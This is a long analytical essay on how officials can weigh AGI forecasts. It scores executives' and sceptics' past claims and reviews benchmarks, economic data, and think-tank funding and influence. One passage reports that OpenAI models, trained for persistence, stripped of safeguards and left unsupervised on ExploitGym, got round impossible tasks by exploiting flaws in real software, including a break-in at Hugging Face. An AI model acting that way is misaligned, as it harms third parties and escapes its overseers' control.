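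An executive's statement is much more informative when it plays AGI down than when it talks AGI up, because playing it down goes against the speaker's interest. Altman's remarks that AGI would "matter much less" than people think do not count as an example, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave him a possible reason to lower expectations.

The last row is the only case in which hearing a forecast should make someone more sceptical. In that case, executives talk about AGI more when progress is poor, for instance to calm investors after a disappointing product. Merchant thinks OpenAI did this in July 2024, introducing its five-level scale because it had gone months without a major advance and customers were losing patience. Brockman's remark about the AGI era, by contrast, accompanied the launch of a powerful new model. A study of the kind described above could show which pattern is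 more typical, which sceptics have reason to find out if they want to treat AGI talk as a bad sign.

Counting how many executives agree can also mislead the official. If five executives each made the forecast independently, with the same 95 and 80 percent probabilities, the official's estimate should rise from 30 to about 50 percent. But the executives aren't independent, and they often raise money from the same investors, so the fifth forecast adds much less evidence than the first. Outside forecasters who base their estimates on what the companies report also add less evidence than independent ones would.

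## How the forecasts and the dismissals have fared

Officials deciding how far to trust a forecaster can also look at their record. By December 2026, some of the best-known claims on both sides could be checked. The dates executives predicted have tended to be too early, while sceptics have repeatedly underestimated what models would be able to do a year or two later.

### The executives' deadlines

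| Claim | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI will be smarter than any human | Around the end of 2025 | Failed |
| Altman, January 2025: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | No date | No way to score it |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 percent of code | Within three to six months | Failed for software in general |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Within one to five years | Open until 2030 |
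| Altman, September 2025: models will do things that people cannot | 2030 | Came true early |

Musk's forecast missed by a wide margin. In October 2025, two months before his deadline, Mazeika and colleagues published the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of them. "Smarter than any human" is vague, but no sensible reading of it fits that result. Musk had also said that AI was improving by a factor of ten every year, or even every six to nine months. Nobody can check that, because he didn't say what he was measuring. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, objected that such figures have no statistical meaning.

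In January 2025 Altman claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and the obvious test is whether it then did so using that method. Twenty months later Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, but people disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, so the claim remains unsettled. Altman's prediction for 2030 was much easier to meet, since pocket calculators already do things that people can't. It also holds on a stricter reading, because in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

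Amodei forecast in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, and added that it might be writing essentially all code within a year, but didn't say whose code. For software as a whole, the 90 percent forecast had clearly failed by September 2025. The next month Amodei said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies Anthropic worked with, which narrowed the claim after its deadline had passed. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, so the forecast was largely right about where programming was heading, though wrong about the date.

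Amodei's jobs forecast to Axios included the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. The evidence so far points to a much smaller effect, mostly on the young. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so other factors probably contributed there. None of this rules out a sharp change by 2030, but the forecast loss of entry-level jobs is far larger than any measured so far.

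Amodei's other well-known forecast, that AGI "could come as early as 2026", is almost impossible to prove wrong because "could" allows for any outcome. An official could reasonably treat such forecasts as the earliest plausible dates and plan for later ones.

### What 76 percent of researchers doubted

Sceptics seldom offer dates of their own. They rely more on surveys, especially one that AAAI (2025) ran for a panel report on the future of AI research, in which 76 percent of respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI. Of the 475 people who took part, two thirds worked at universities and 19 percent at companies, and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder, 53 percent came from North America. Most respondents probably had no access to the leading labs' unreleased models, but also no shares in those labs.

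Salvaggio quotes the report's finding that 76 percent of respondents think "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI is "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Only 31 percent, or about 150 people, chose embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot), and AAAI warned readers to keep the resulting bias in mind. The 76 percent is also a share of only those who chose the AGI questions, who may be far fewer than all 475 respondents.

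The question also had no date. A researcher who expected somebody to find a missing method by 2027 could have answered "very unlikely", and so could one who expected AGI in 2100. Somebody who thought scaling would work, but not until 2060, would have been in the minority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had a similar doubt about the method, telling AFP that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). By then companies were already combining scaling with other techniques. The 76 percent could therefore be right about scaling and still see AGI within a few years. Salvaggio's article puts the survey under the heading "AGI is Unlikely in the Near Term", which is a stronger claim than the answers support.

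The AI Now Institute cites a second figure from the same survey, that 84 percent of respondents called the neural networks behind large models "insufficient to achieve AGI". RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* gives the 84 percent for a weaker statement, that relying *solely* on neural networks is insufficient, which leaves room for combining them with other methods. Many respondents seem to have had a combination in mind, since The Decoder reports that over 60 percent thought human-like reasoning needs at least half symbolic methods, meaning programs that follow explicit logical rules. Alpöge's proof combined the two, since Claude is a neural network and the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step by explicit rules.

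Salvaggio also cites the 77 percent who would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly, and reads this as agreement that AGI distracts from better goals. But a researcher who thought AGI was close and dangerous would give the same answer. RTInsights mentions a smaller group that wanted to halt the research until someone knows how to control AGI. People who thought AGI was out of reach would have little reason to want this.

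### 2047 or 2116

Kannegieter relied on a larger survey in his reply to Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027. He wrote that researchers gave even odds of full labour automation only in the 2100s, and of automating complex work such as AI research in 2060. The figures on labour come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, who surveyed 2,778 researchers with recent papers in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked about something close to AGI in two ways, and gave each respondent only some of the questions:

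| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers | Unaided machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| Year with a 10 percent chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50 percent chance | 2047 | 2116 |
| Same, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

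Both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and write that they don't know what accounts for it. They think that if the two questions describe the same event, the difference would seem to come from the wording. Another possible reason they give is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They also suggest that the question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and that thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

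The wording of the question about tasks also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents which year they would give a 50 percent chance, and the typical answer was 17 years away. They asked the other half how likely the event was by particular years, and those answers implied 34 years. "What researchers expect" can therefore mean about 2040, about 2057 or 2116, depending on the question. Kannegieter had a reason to choose the date for AI research, because Aschenbrenner's argument depends on automating it. But his readers wouldn't have learned about the 2047 date, or that the same researchers gave a 10 percent chance of machines beating people at every task by 2027, the year he was arguing against. That is twice the 5 percent at which preparing became worthwhile in the planners' version of the earlier calculation.

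The researchers' answers were steadier when the questions were concrete. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by one year on average, while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier by 13 years and the date for full automation by 48. This is a good reason to put more weight on forecasts of particular abilities, some of which we can already check. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took AI three years.

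That was a large error by researchers with no obvious reason to exaggerate in either direction. They may turn out to be right about other things. They estimated that it would be 17 years before a robot could install the wiring in a new house, and the mathematics results give no reason to think that is too long. Their error was about work that a model can do entirely on a computer, and AI research is work of that kind.

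### Scoring a probability

A forecast with odds is easier to score fairly than one that says AGI will or won't come. One common method, the Brier score, takes the probability that a forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. Lower scores are better. Suppose the event is that AI outperforms people at practically all cognitive work by the end of 2027:

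| Forecaster | Chance given | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsay | About 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | 10 percent | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| AI Futures Project, lowest estimate | 35 percent | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| AI Futures Project, highest estimate | 65 percent | 0.12 | 0.42 |

The comparison is rough because the forecasters used somewhat different definitions, but it shows how little Lindsay gains from being certain. If AGI doesn't come by the end of 2027, a 10 percent forecast scores almost as well as a forecast of zero, and if it does come, the 10 percent forecast scores much better. A single event wouldn't prove any of them a good or bad forecaster, because events given a 35 percent chance should fail to happen about two times in three. Musk and Altman gave no odds for the claims in the first table, so we can't score those claims this way.

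### The test that AI Now called a poor proxy

In 2025 the AI Now Institute criticized labs for citing tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI, as evidence that AGI was close. It wrote that these tests measure only a narrow ability to answer closed questions and are "poor proxies" for what the companies promise, such as curing cancer or solving climate change.

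Epoch added an even harder part, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the only problem still unsolved by any AI, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. Within 14 months, these results had disproved any 2025 claim that language models could not solve Tier 4.

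AI Now didn't predict that, but argued that a high score wouldn't mean much outside the test. The evidence on this is mixed. The test was a decent proxy for mathematics, since models went from answering closed questions to proving open conjectures in the same year. It was a much worse proxy for paid work. Astra, which had solved nearly all of the mathematics test, scored about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index in the table Anthropic published in November 2026. That means it failed to match a professional on almost four in five freelance projects.

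Even so, scores on the index have risen faster than most sceptics expected. Storm cited a score of 2.5 percent in April, but in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. When scores rise this quickly, arguments based on current scores soon go out of date, especially those of think tanks that publish reports once or twice a year.

The AI Now Institute also quotes Thomas Wolf, the chief science officer of Hugging Face, who argued that present tests measure whether a system is an obedient student, not whether it can question what it has learned and propose something bold. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly answers this objection, since no student could have found it in a textbook. But Bernhard Riemann posed the question, and according to Mowshowitz, Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A system that decided for itself which question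 was worth asking would be better evidence against Wolf's argument.

### The summer that Gebru and Bender called hype

On September 22, 2026, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender published "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype" in *MIT Technology Review*. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), they argued that the summer's impressive claims tended to look weaker when independent experts examined them, and that policymakers should listen to those experts rather than to press releases.

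Their example from mathematics was a result OpenAI had announced for Astra. They wrote that mathematicians were impressed at first but then decided the work was less novel than it had seemed. Some accused the company of plagiarism. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University's Courant Institute, suggested in a statement that OpenAI had improperly borrowed other people's work. Hundreds of mathematicians had also signed a warning that the industry has a commercial reason to exaggerate.

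MIT Technology Review's *1万のAIエージェントがミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、人間の数学者に残る役割は？* (2026), published in the magazine's Japanese edition, describes a dispute over a Millennium Prize problem. Two mathematicians had worked on the problem for a year with publicly available models without fully solving it. OpenAI then used an internal model and about 10,000 agents to solve it in days, at a cost of several million dollars.

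If OpenAI relied on ideas that people had already worked out, it owes them credit, and the model's share of the achievement is smaller than a press release might suggest. That matters for AGI because finishing someone else's argument takes less originality than starting one. But the dispute over credit doesn't cast doubt on whether the model solved the problem. OpenAI's internal system did something the mathematicians hadn't done with good ideas, a year and the best public models.

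The episode also undercuts Kannegieter's reason for doubting in 2024 that the labs were hiding breakthroughs. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had said its internal models weren't far ahead of the free ones. By the summer of 2026, the gap between internal and public models was large enough to decide who solved the problem. Independent experts can't judge a model they have never used, so Gebru and Bender's advice to rely on them works better for published results than for forecasts of what the labs will do next.

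Their article was soon out of date. On October 6 OpenAI released a broad set of new results, this time after consulting an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The Riemann proof followed in November, in 17 million lines of Lean, and the community that maintains the language certified it as correct the next day. By then mathematicians were calling the run of results the "mathocalypse". *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) describes a discussion at MIT whose participants no longer asked whether the results were real, and instead discussed the quality of AI mathematics and colleagues who refuse to use the machines, whom they called "AI vegans".

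Gebru and Bender had a stronger argument when they wrote that mathematics and programming suit AI companies because a computer can check the answers. A developer can let a model try millions of times and keep what works, which isn't possible with a diplomatic negotiation or a hospital's staffing plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same point more fully after the October release. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or might only be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with "no generality whatsoever". OpenAI had not described its procedure, training data or failure rate, so nobody outside the company could tell which.

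Marcus is right that a proof, even of a famous problem, can't settle whether progress extends beyond subjects where a program can check the answers. The Remote Labor Index is slightly better evidence, because no program can certify the finished projects and people have to judge them. The index's rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent would be hard to explain if progress were confined to checkable subjects. But the index covers work that can be specified and sent to a freelancer, so it doesn't show how well the models would do in jobs with unclear aims and long-standing colleagues.

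Gebru and Bender wrote that security experts saw the break-in at Hugging Face as a case of negligence by OpenAI, not of machines acting on their own. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) gives details that support this. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. It had trained the models to be persistent, removed many of their safeguards and left them running for weeks without enough supervision. When the tasks seemed impossible, the models looked for a way around them and exploited flaws in real software.

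This is a good argument about who was responsible, but it doesn't show that anyone oversold the models' abilities. OpenAI could have left a much weaker system unsupervised for just as long without endangering Hugging Face. Hattiangadi and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to that of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that can also satisfy its instructions in ways its designers didn't intend. The comparison fits the kind of mistake, but the consequences of the mistake depend on what the machine can do.

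### An attack that outsiders could check

Gebru and Bender also questioned Anthropic's claim that Mythos was better than most security experts at finding flaws in software. Khlaaf had complained in April that outsiders could not evaluate the model, but a case from July gave them something to examine. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that is meant to prevent forgery even by quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

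Anthropic said that the attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half. An attack on a 128-bit scheme takes about 2^128 steps. Halving the strength to 64 bits reduces that to about 2^64, some 18 billion billion times fewer.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com, a site that covers this kind of cryptography. Their decision is better evidence than any endorsement, because they had spent years on HAWK and had every reason to look for a mistake in the attack. They didn't need access to Mythos to check it, because the design was public and cryptographers can check the mathematics of an attack whether a person or a machine found it. The two years of expert review also provide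 a rough version of the comparison Khlaaf had asked for between the model and existing methods.

The case leaves some of Khlaaf's questions unanswered. One success can't give a false-positive rate, because it doesn't show how many designs the model attacked without result or how many wrong attacks the researcher had to discard. HAWK was not in use, so no user was in danger. Anthropic's April announcement was about finding flaws in an operating system, which is a different task from breaking a mathematical design. Khlaaf's charge that outsiders couldn't check Mythos was fair at the time and still applies to the model's overall reliability, but it no longer supports the suspicion that there was nothing behind the announcement.

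### "Baseless"

Some sceptics haven't changed their view. On November 4, 2026, Hattiangadi and colleagues, six academics writing for Tech Policy Press, called the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". They were replying to Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, who predict in a paper that companies will have fully automated AI research by 2028 and that very rapid progress will follow.

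They argue that AI improves through many kinds of work, including the design of models, chips and training environments, and that a bottleneck in any one of them could hold up the rest. Progress might even require a discovery in cognitive science that nobody has made. Chan and colleagues don't say exactly which improvements would lead to superhuman AI, so their forecast is highly uncertain. These are good reasons not to treat 2028 as settled.

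But Hattiangadi and colleagues conclude that the chance is tiny, and uncertainty doesn't imply that. Nobody can know that the bottlenecks will hold without knowing where they are. The paper also argues that no one knows how to build AGI, because otherwise someone would have built it. The same could be said of any invention the day before it was made. When the paper was published, nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis either, and Alpöge released his proof 16 days later. Hattiangadi and colleagues also ask why machines should be able to work out how to build something more intelligent than people if people can't. The question is fair, but it was more persuasive before machines began to solve problems that people had failed to solve.

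### An economy that has barely noticed

The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from economic statistics. The AI Now Institute quotes a test that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed in February 2025: "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10 percent." World growth has come nowhere near that. Axios reported that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. That is fast for a rich country, but it was partly due to business spending on the AI build-out, which reflects what investors expect from AI rather than what AI has produced.

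In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that data centre construction had so far raised US output by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money goes on imported equipment, and that rising share prices brought the total to about 0.6 percent. He called the signs that AI was making workers more productive "debatable and not large". This is consistent with data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which found that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, with growth at the low end of its range over the past two years. If machines were already doing a large share of the country's mental work, that growth rate should have been rising.

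These statistics count against executives who said AI would transform the economy by now, and they fit the adoption-first view that a country benefits from AI only as fast as its firms learn to use it. They are much weaker evidence of how capable the models are. Fable 5.2 had been on sale for less than a month at the end of November, and a firm can take years to reorganize around a new tool. A lab's unreleased models hardly affect national output, except through what the company spends on them. Low productivity growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with AGI in 2028, though it is a reason to doubt that AGI would change most people's lives in the same year.

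### No agreed finish line

The disagreement over definitions also still favours the sceptics. Ben Goertzel, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. Salvaggio collected other definitions in 2025. Amodei's was a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. Suleyman suggested a system that could turn $100,000 into $1 million, so a model could meet either definition without meeting the other.

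OpenAI's charter sets a fairer standard for the company, since OpenAI wrote it: outperforming people at most economically valuable work. On the Remote Labor Index, Astra matched or beat professionals on about a fifth of the projects, and the best public model did so on about two fifths. Matching a professional is also easier than outperforming one, and freelance projects that can be sent over the internet are probably among the easier work for an AI. By the charter's standard, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era too soon. But the best score rose by nearly 39 percentage points in about a year, and another nine points would take it past half.

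## Funding of the think tanks and their influence on officials

Think tanks rely on donors, who usually have opinions about AI. Critics who suspect Altman of telling investors what they want to hear should be ready to say whether they do the same with their own donors, and so should organizations that want governments to plan for AGI.

### Who pays

Funding from AI companies is easiest to see at ITIF, the technology policy foundation for which Castro argued against pre-release approval of AI models. According to ITIF's *Our Supporters*, donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI. The list doesn't give individual amounts, so readers can't tell how much of ITIF's budget comes from each company.

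CNAS also takes money from companies. Its donors in fiscal year 2020 included Google, Facebook and Microsoft, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile by a conservative research group. CNAS advertises that its corporate partners "shape strategic policy conversations". Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant to CNAS of about $5.1 million over three years for its work on AI governance.

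Most of the money Open Philanthropy has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The charity, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, reported having directed more than $4 billion since 2014, only part of it to AI (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has long worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). His stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) also found personal ties between the charity and Anthropic. An Open Philanthropy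 programme officer sat on Anthropic's board at the time, and the charity's former chief executive is married to Daniela Amodei.

RAND gets most of its money from government contracts. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million in fiscal year 2025, of which federal agencies paid $334 million, or 71 percent, and private companies paid less than 1 percent. Gifts and foundation grants came to about $91 million. In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million for research on AI risk and biosecurity, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. That September Matheny joined the trust that oversees Anthropic. RAND told Politico that it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and that he had no financial interest in the company.

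RAND's donors in 2025 also included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main known backer of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. The project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major donor it doesn't name. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends that Tallinn give the project about $2 million. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, so the forecasters have closer ties to the industry than their lack of a product suggests. But a donor who wanted to protect that investment would be unlikely to fund people who are calling for Anthropic to stop.

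The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, began with money from two foundations. One of them, the Dreamery Foundation, is part of the philanthropy of CFG's co-founder Steven Schuurman. CFG's *Funding principles* rule out "primary funding" from governments and corporations, which leaves room for smaller sums. Its programme funders include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a British government research agency called ARIA, and ACX Grants, run by Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. CFG spent €7.28 million in 2025, took in €5.58 million and covered the rest from reserves, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). An organization running such a deficit has to please new donors, and some of the likeliest are people who worry about advanced AI.

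The AI Now Institute has accepted no corporate money since mid-2022. According to InfluenceWatch, its funders in June 2024 were the Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, and two organizations that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up, the Omidyar Network and Luminate. Granted AI, a site for people seeking grants, reports a further $2 million from the MacArthur Foundation.

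Much the same foundations support the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded and where Hanna works. Ford, MacArthur, the Kapor Center and Open Society paid for its start, according to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute*. The grant recorded in the Ford Foundation's *Code for Science and Society* added $1.1 million in 2023. Ten foundations, four of which have funded AI Now, have since formed a $500 million coalition to give ordinary people more say over AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists coalition grants of $500,000 each to DAIR and to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby works.

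The planners have had much more money so far. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to one institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The new coalition could narrow the gap, depending on how much of its money goes to critics of the industry.

### What a list of donors can show

RAND, CNAS and AI Now all promise that donors don't dictate their findings. CNAS goes furthest, asserting its editorial control in the letter accepting each gift. But donors still decide who gets to write, even if no one changes the findings to please them. The Washington Examiner, in an article otherwise hostile to Open Philanthropy, concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

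Suppose that, of ten equally good analysts, five expect AGI soon and five don't. A donor who fears AGI pays four of the believers and one of the doubters to work in Washington. An official who consults the five who were hired hears four say that AGI is near and one disagree, although expert opinion is evenly split and nobody has been dishonest. A donor who wants to hear about present harms can skew the advice the other way. Funding is therefore a good reason to give little weight to agreement among think tanks with the same donor, but a much weaker reason to reject any one think tank's argument.

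The donor also matters more when readers have to take a claim on trust. Anyone can check Merchant's dates for OpenAI's announcements or Castro's figure for how long the aviation regulator takes to certify an aircraft, so it makes little difference who paid for them. Funding matters more for a judgement such as the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent, which rests partly on the forecasters' feel for the evidence.

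Donors are also poor predictors of what a think tank will publish. The Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs* lists Open Philanthropy, Facebook and Microsoft as funders, yet Carnegie published O'Shaughnessy's warning about superintelligence hype. CNAS took a grant from Open Philanthropy and later posted advice to stop obsessing over AGI. Anthropic funds ITIF, yet Castro's article opposed the kind of power Amodei requested a few weeks later.

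Castro's article would, however, have suited most of ITIF's other donors. None of the companies on ITIF's donor list would welcome AI Now's proposals to reduce the power of the largest technology companies, so ITIF has little reason to make similar ones. AI Now seems just as unlikely to publish a defence of data centres. Donors probably influence which subjects a think tank avoids more than what it concludes about the subjects it covers.

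Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could entrench OpenAI and Anthropic by promoting licences. A spokesman for the charity answered that rules on the most advanced models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. As with the bills in Congress, whether the rules would favour the two companies depends on who has to comply. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic gave him an interest in its success, but he said that any returns would go back into philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy had given $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, before Anthropic existed. His fear of dangerous AI seems to explain both the grants and the investment at least as well as greed does.

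### Four kinds of influence

Claims that a think tank is influential usually rest on one of these:

- Access, when officials meet its staff or invite them to testify. The AI Futures Project, in Manifund's *AI Futures Project*, described meeting members of Congress at their request.
- Citation, when officials or journalists quote its work.
- Adoption, when a government does what it recommended.
- Movement of staff between it and government.

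Think tanks can easily gain and lose access to officials. CNAS encourages its staff to advise presidential campaigns in their own time and calls this "core to the Center's impact". In 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would limit ties with CNAS and bar service members from certain fellowships at the affected institutions. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, said he wanted a more rigorous education for military leaders, a reason unrelated to AGI.

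Citation counts also need some care. The 18 newest entries on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page cover about five weeks in October and November 2026 and include two from the *New York Times*. Seven are about an event AI Now helped to organize, and two come from the newsletter of Merchant, its journalist in residence. The total is still impressive for an institute with a staff of about twenty, but it is better evidence of interest among journalists than of influence on ministers.

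Think tanks most want to claim that officials adopted their ideas, but this is the hardest kind of influence to prove. CFG claims in its annual report that its blueprint for a "CERN for AI", a shared European laboratory, helped move the idea to the top of the EU's agenda. But Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had suggested the idea in 2024, before CFG wrote the blueprint. CFG may well have helped sustain interest in the idea and develop its details. It has a stronger claim to have influenced the Commission's 2025 foresight report, which referred to some of its ideas about AI and jobs, though such a reference doesn't commit officials to act.

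A government may agree with a think tank because both reacted to the same event, because the think tank recommended what officials already wanted, or because somebody else persuaded the officials. The dispute over President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. In a 2024 letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had given Congress a few weeks earlier.

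Six matches out of six are stronger evidence of RAND's influence if the recommendations were unusual. If each was so widely discussed that officials had a 90 percent chance of adopting it anyway, and the choices were independent, all six would have appeared about 53 percent of the time without RAND's help. If each had a 50 percent chance, that would have happened less than 2 percent of the time. A match on an unusual detail, such as a particular reporting threshold, is therefore stronger evidence than several matches on general ideas.

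Written drafts are much better evidence of influence. Cruz cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" drafts for Biden's executive order on AI, particularly for the section on the most powerful models. RAND said it had only offered initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes a RAND spokesman as saying that RAND exists to share research. Even by RAND's more modest account, this is the clearest case of a think tank on either side affecting federal AI policy. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

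### Signs of the planners' influence

The planners often cite Ben Buchanan, Biden's top adviser on AI. In a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein, quoted in a forum post on *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, he said that the administration had been building a foundation for something "that was not going to arrive during our time in office" and that its successors would have to address. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* adds that he expected transformative AI before the end of the decade and was urging journalists and policymakers to take the possibility more seriously. A senior White House official therefore shared the planners' view, but this does not show whether a think tank persuaded him.

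The New York Times' *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* accurately introduced Buchanan as someone "not connected to an A.I. lab", but he had come to the White House from CSET. Matheny, CSET's founding director, had moved there and hired him under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy wasn't paying for his time in office. Buchanan says he complied with every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. He probably brought his opinions with him from CSET, as any appointee would, and the influence came from the choice of whom to hire.

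The policy most closely linked to Buchanan is the restriction on selling advanced chips to China. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes interviews with former Biden officials, some of whom recalled thinking that AGI or a self-improving system could arrive soon and that China must not build it first. Farrell gives much of the credit, or blame, to CSET and to Eric Schmidt's leadership of a national commission on AI. If this is right, belief in near AGI affected one of the most important trade decisions of the decade. But officials could also have supported the controls simply to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons. Farrell's evidence is that the belief mattered to some officials, not that the policy would have failed without it.

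Congressional fellowships may not explain senators' interest in AGI. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Mike Rounds each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity from the Horizon Institute, a programme that Open Philanthropy paid to start. The *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* records that Blumenthal called AGI "here and now" in September 2024, and that Rounds introduced a bill in July 2025 to give the Pentagon an AGI steering committee. But Horizon says it doesn't direct fellows to particular offices, and a senator already interested in AI is more likely to want a fellow. Mitt Romney said in 2023 that expert testimony, including that of RAND's Jeff Alstott, had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that he was already afraid before the hearing.

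AI companies also speak to officials directly. Days before Trump's second inauguration, Altman told him that AGI would arrive during his term. No think tank on either side has that kind of access, so when a president starts to talk about superintelligence, think tanks are a less likely cause than the companies.

The June 2026 order, with its voluntary access for up to 30 days before release, is close to what several planners wanted. The AI model Mythos probably influenced it more than any think tank report did. Encode, an advocacy group, noted that news of a stricter draft emerged while the administration was meeting companies about Mythos. According to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks then reportedly persuaded Trump to drop that draft. The planners may have helped by having proposals for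 testing ready. AI Now also looks for such opportunities, and describes its method as finding and using "actionable policy windows".

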